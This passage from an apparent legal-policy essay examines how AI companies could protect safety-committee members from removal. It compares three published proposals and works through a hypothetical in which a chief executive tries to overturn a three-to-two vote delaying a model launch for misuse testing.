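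Even stockholders with enough shares would probably lose a case over an overseer's removal. Under the Delaware Code, directors meet their duty if they are informed and disinterested, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Replacing a committee member would rarely be that unreasonable. People an unsafe model might harm can't sue on this basis, because directors owe them no duty under the public benefit rules.

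A specific clause in the charter would avoid most of these problems. The court would only have to decide whether the company had broken the clause, and section 367 apparently wouldn't apply, so a stockholder with one share could sue. But stockholders who want the launch won't sue, which is another reason to give the member a share.

A removal clause that only a regulator can enforce is weaker than one that a member can enforce herself. The rules on public benefit corporations give attorneys general no role. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have power over OpenAI because a charity controls it, but they would need a settlement or another law to have this power over Anthropic. Public enforcers also have their own priorities, and the president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners at will.

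### What three earlier proposals include and leave out

| | Schuett and colleagues | Caputo | Yoshino and Lemos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Members of an AI ethics board | Employees on internal safety teams | Members of an independent body |
| Limit on removal | A special majority and a special reason | "Removal protections", without details | Removal only for cause |
| Excluded ground | Substantive decisions | None stated | Decisions the company dislikes |
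| Terms | No recommended length | Objects to yearly rotation but gives no alternative | Fixed and staggered, with no stated length |
| New members | The ethics board should choose them | The board of directors should ratify them | The body should control its own membership |
| Money | Indirect funding, such as a trust funded years ahead | A separate fund | Irrevocable funding |

The three proposals overlap on money and on keeping the chief executive from choosing members. None specifies who decides whether a member has given cause for removal, whether she gets a hearing, or who may amend the rule. These gaps are understandable in articles that argue for protection in general, but a company that adopted any of the three as written would have little more than a rule that members can be removed only for cause.

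Unlike the other two, Yoshino and Lemos want the body to publish reasoned decisions and the company to respond in public. This would help because outsiders could see the connection if a company removed a member a month after she had published an objection. They also criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for its one-year terms, its unpublished agreement and the stockholders' power to override it. The same criticism would apply to a secret removal clause, because outsiders could not tell whether the company had followed it.

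Caputo's proposal is the least detailed on removal, but it is the only one of the three that focuses on the employees who gather the evidence. A safety board whose members are fully protected from removal can still approve a dangerous model if the people who tested it were afraid to report what they found.

### A launch delayed by three votes to two

Suppose an AI company has nine directors, and five of them form a safety committee that must approve every new model. The committee votes three to two to delay a launch by eight weeks so the company can finish its tests for misuse. The chief executive, who is also a director, wants to replace the member who proposed the delay. Every director except the three who voted for the delay supports him, so he has six votes out of nine, including his own.

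If her committee seat has no protection, he needs only one board meeting to replace her. The directors can't act by written consent, because all nine would have to sign, but they can vote six to three to give her seat to one of his supporters. The new committee then approves the launch by three votes to two, possibly the same day.

Suppose the bylaws allow the removal of committee members "only for cause" and add nothing else. The six directors could call the delay neglect of duty and remove her anyway. She would have a good case in court, but the model might be on sale before a judge ruled. The directors also have easier options that don't require accusing her of anything. They can add two of the chief executive's supporters to the committee, which then approves the launch by four votes to three. If they have the power to amend the bylaws, they can repeal the rule. A for-cause rule alone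 therefore delays the launch by a few days at most.

With the full clause in the charter, the committee has exactly five seats, and a launch needs three votes in favor. The board can remove a member only if an arbitrator finds that one of the listed grounds applies and seven of the nine directors then vote for removal. Changing the clause, or avoiding it through a merger or conversion, also requires seven directors' votes.

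The chief executive accuses her of neglect. She has 30 days to reply and keeps her vote while she does. The arbitrator dismisses the charge because it rests on her safety judgment. By then more than half of the eight weeks has passed, and the tests may be nearly finished. The chief executive could look for a seventh vote to change the clause, but it would have to come from one of the three members who supported the delay, and that member could more easily vote for the launch. His best option is to show one of them new evidence that the model is safe, which is how the committee is supposed to work.

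Stockholders could still remove a committee member from the board without cause, and she would then lose her committee seat. To prevent this, the company would have to combine the clause with a classified board or let an independent trust elect her.
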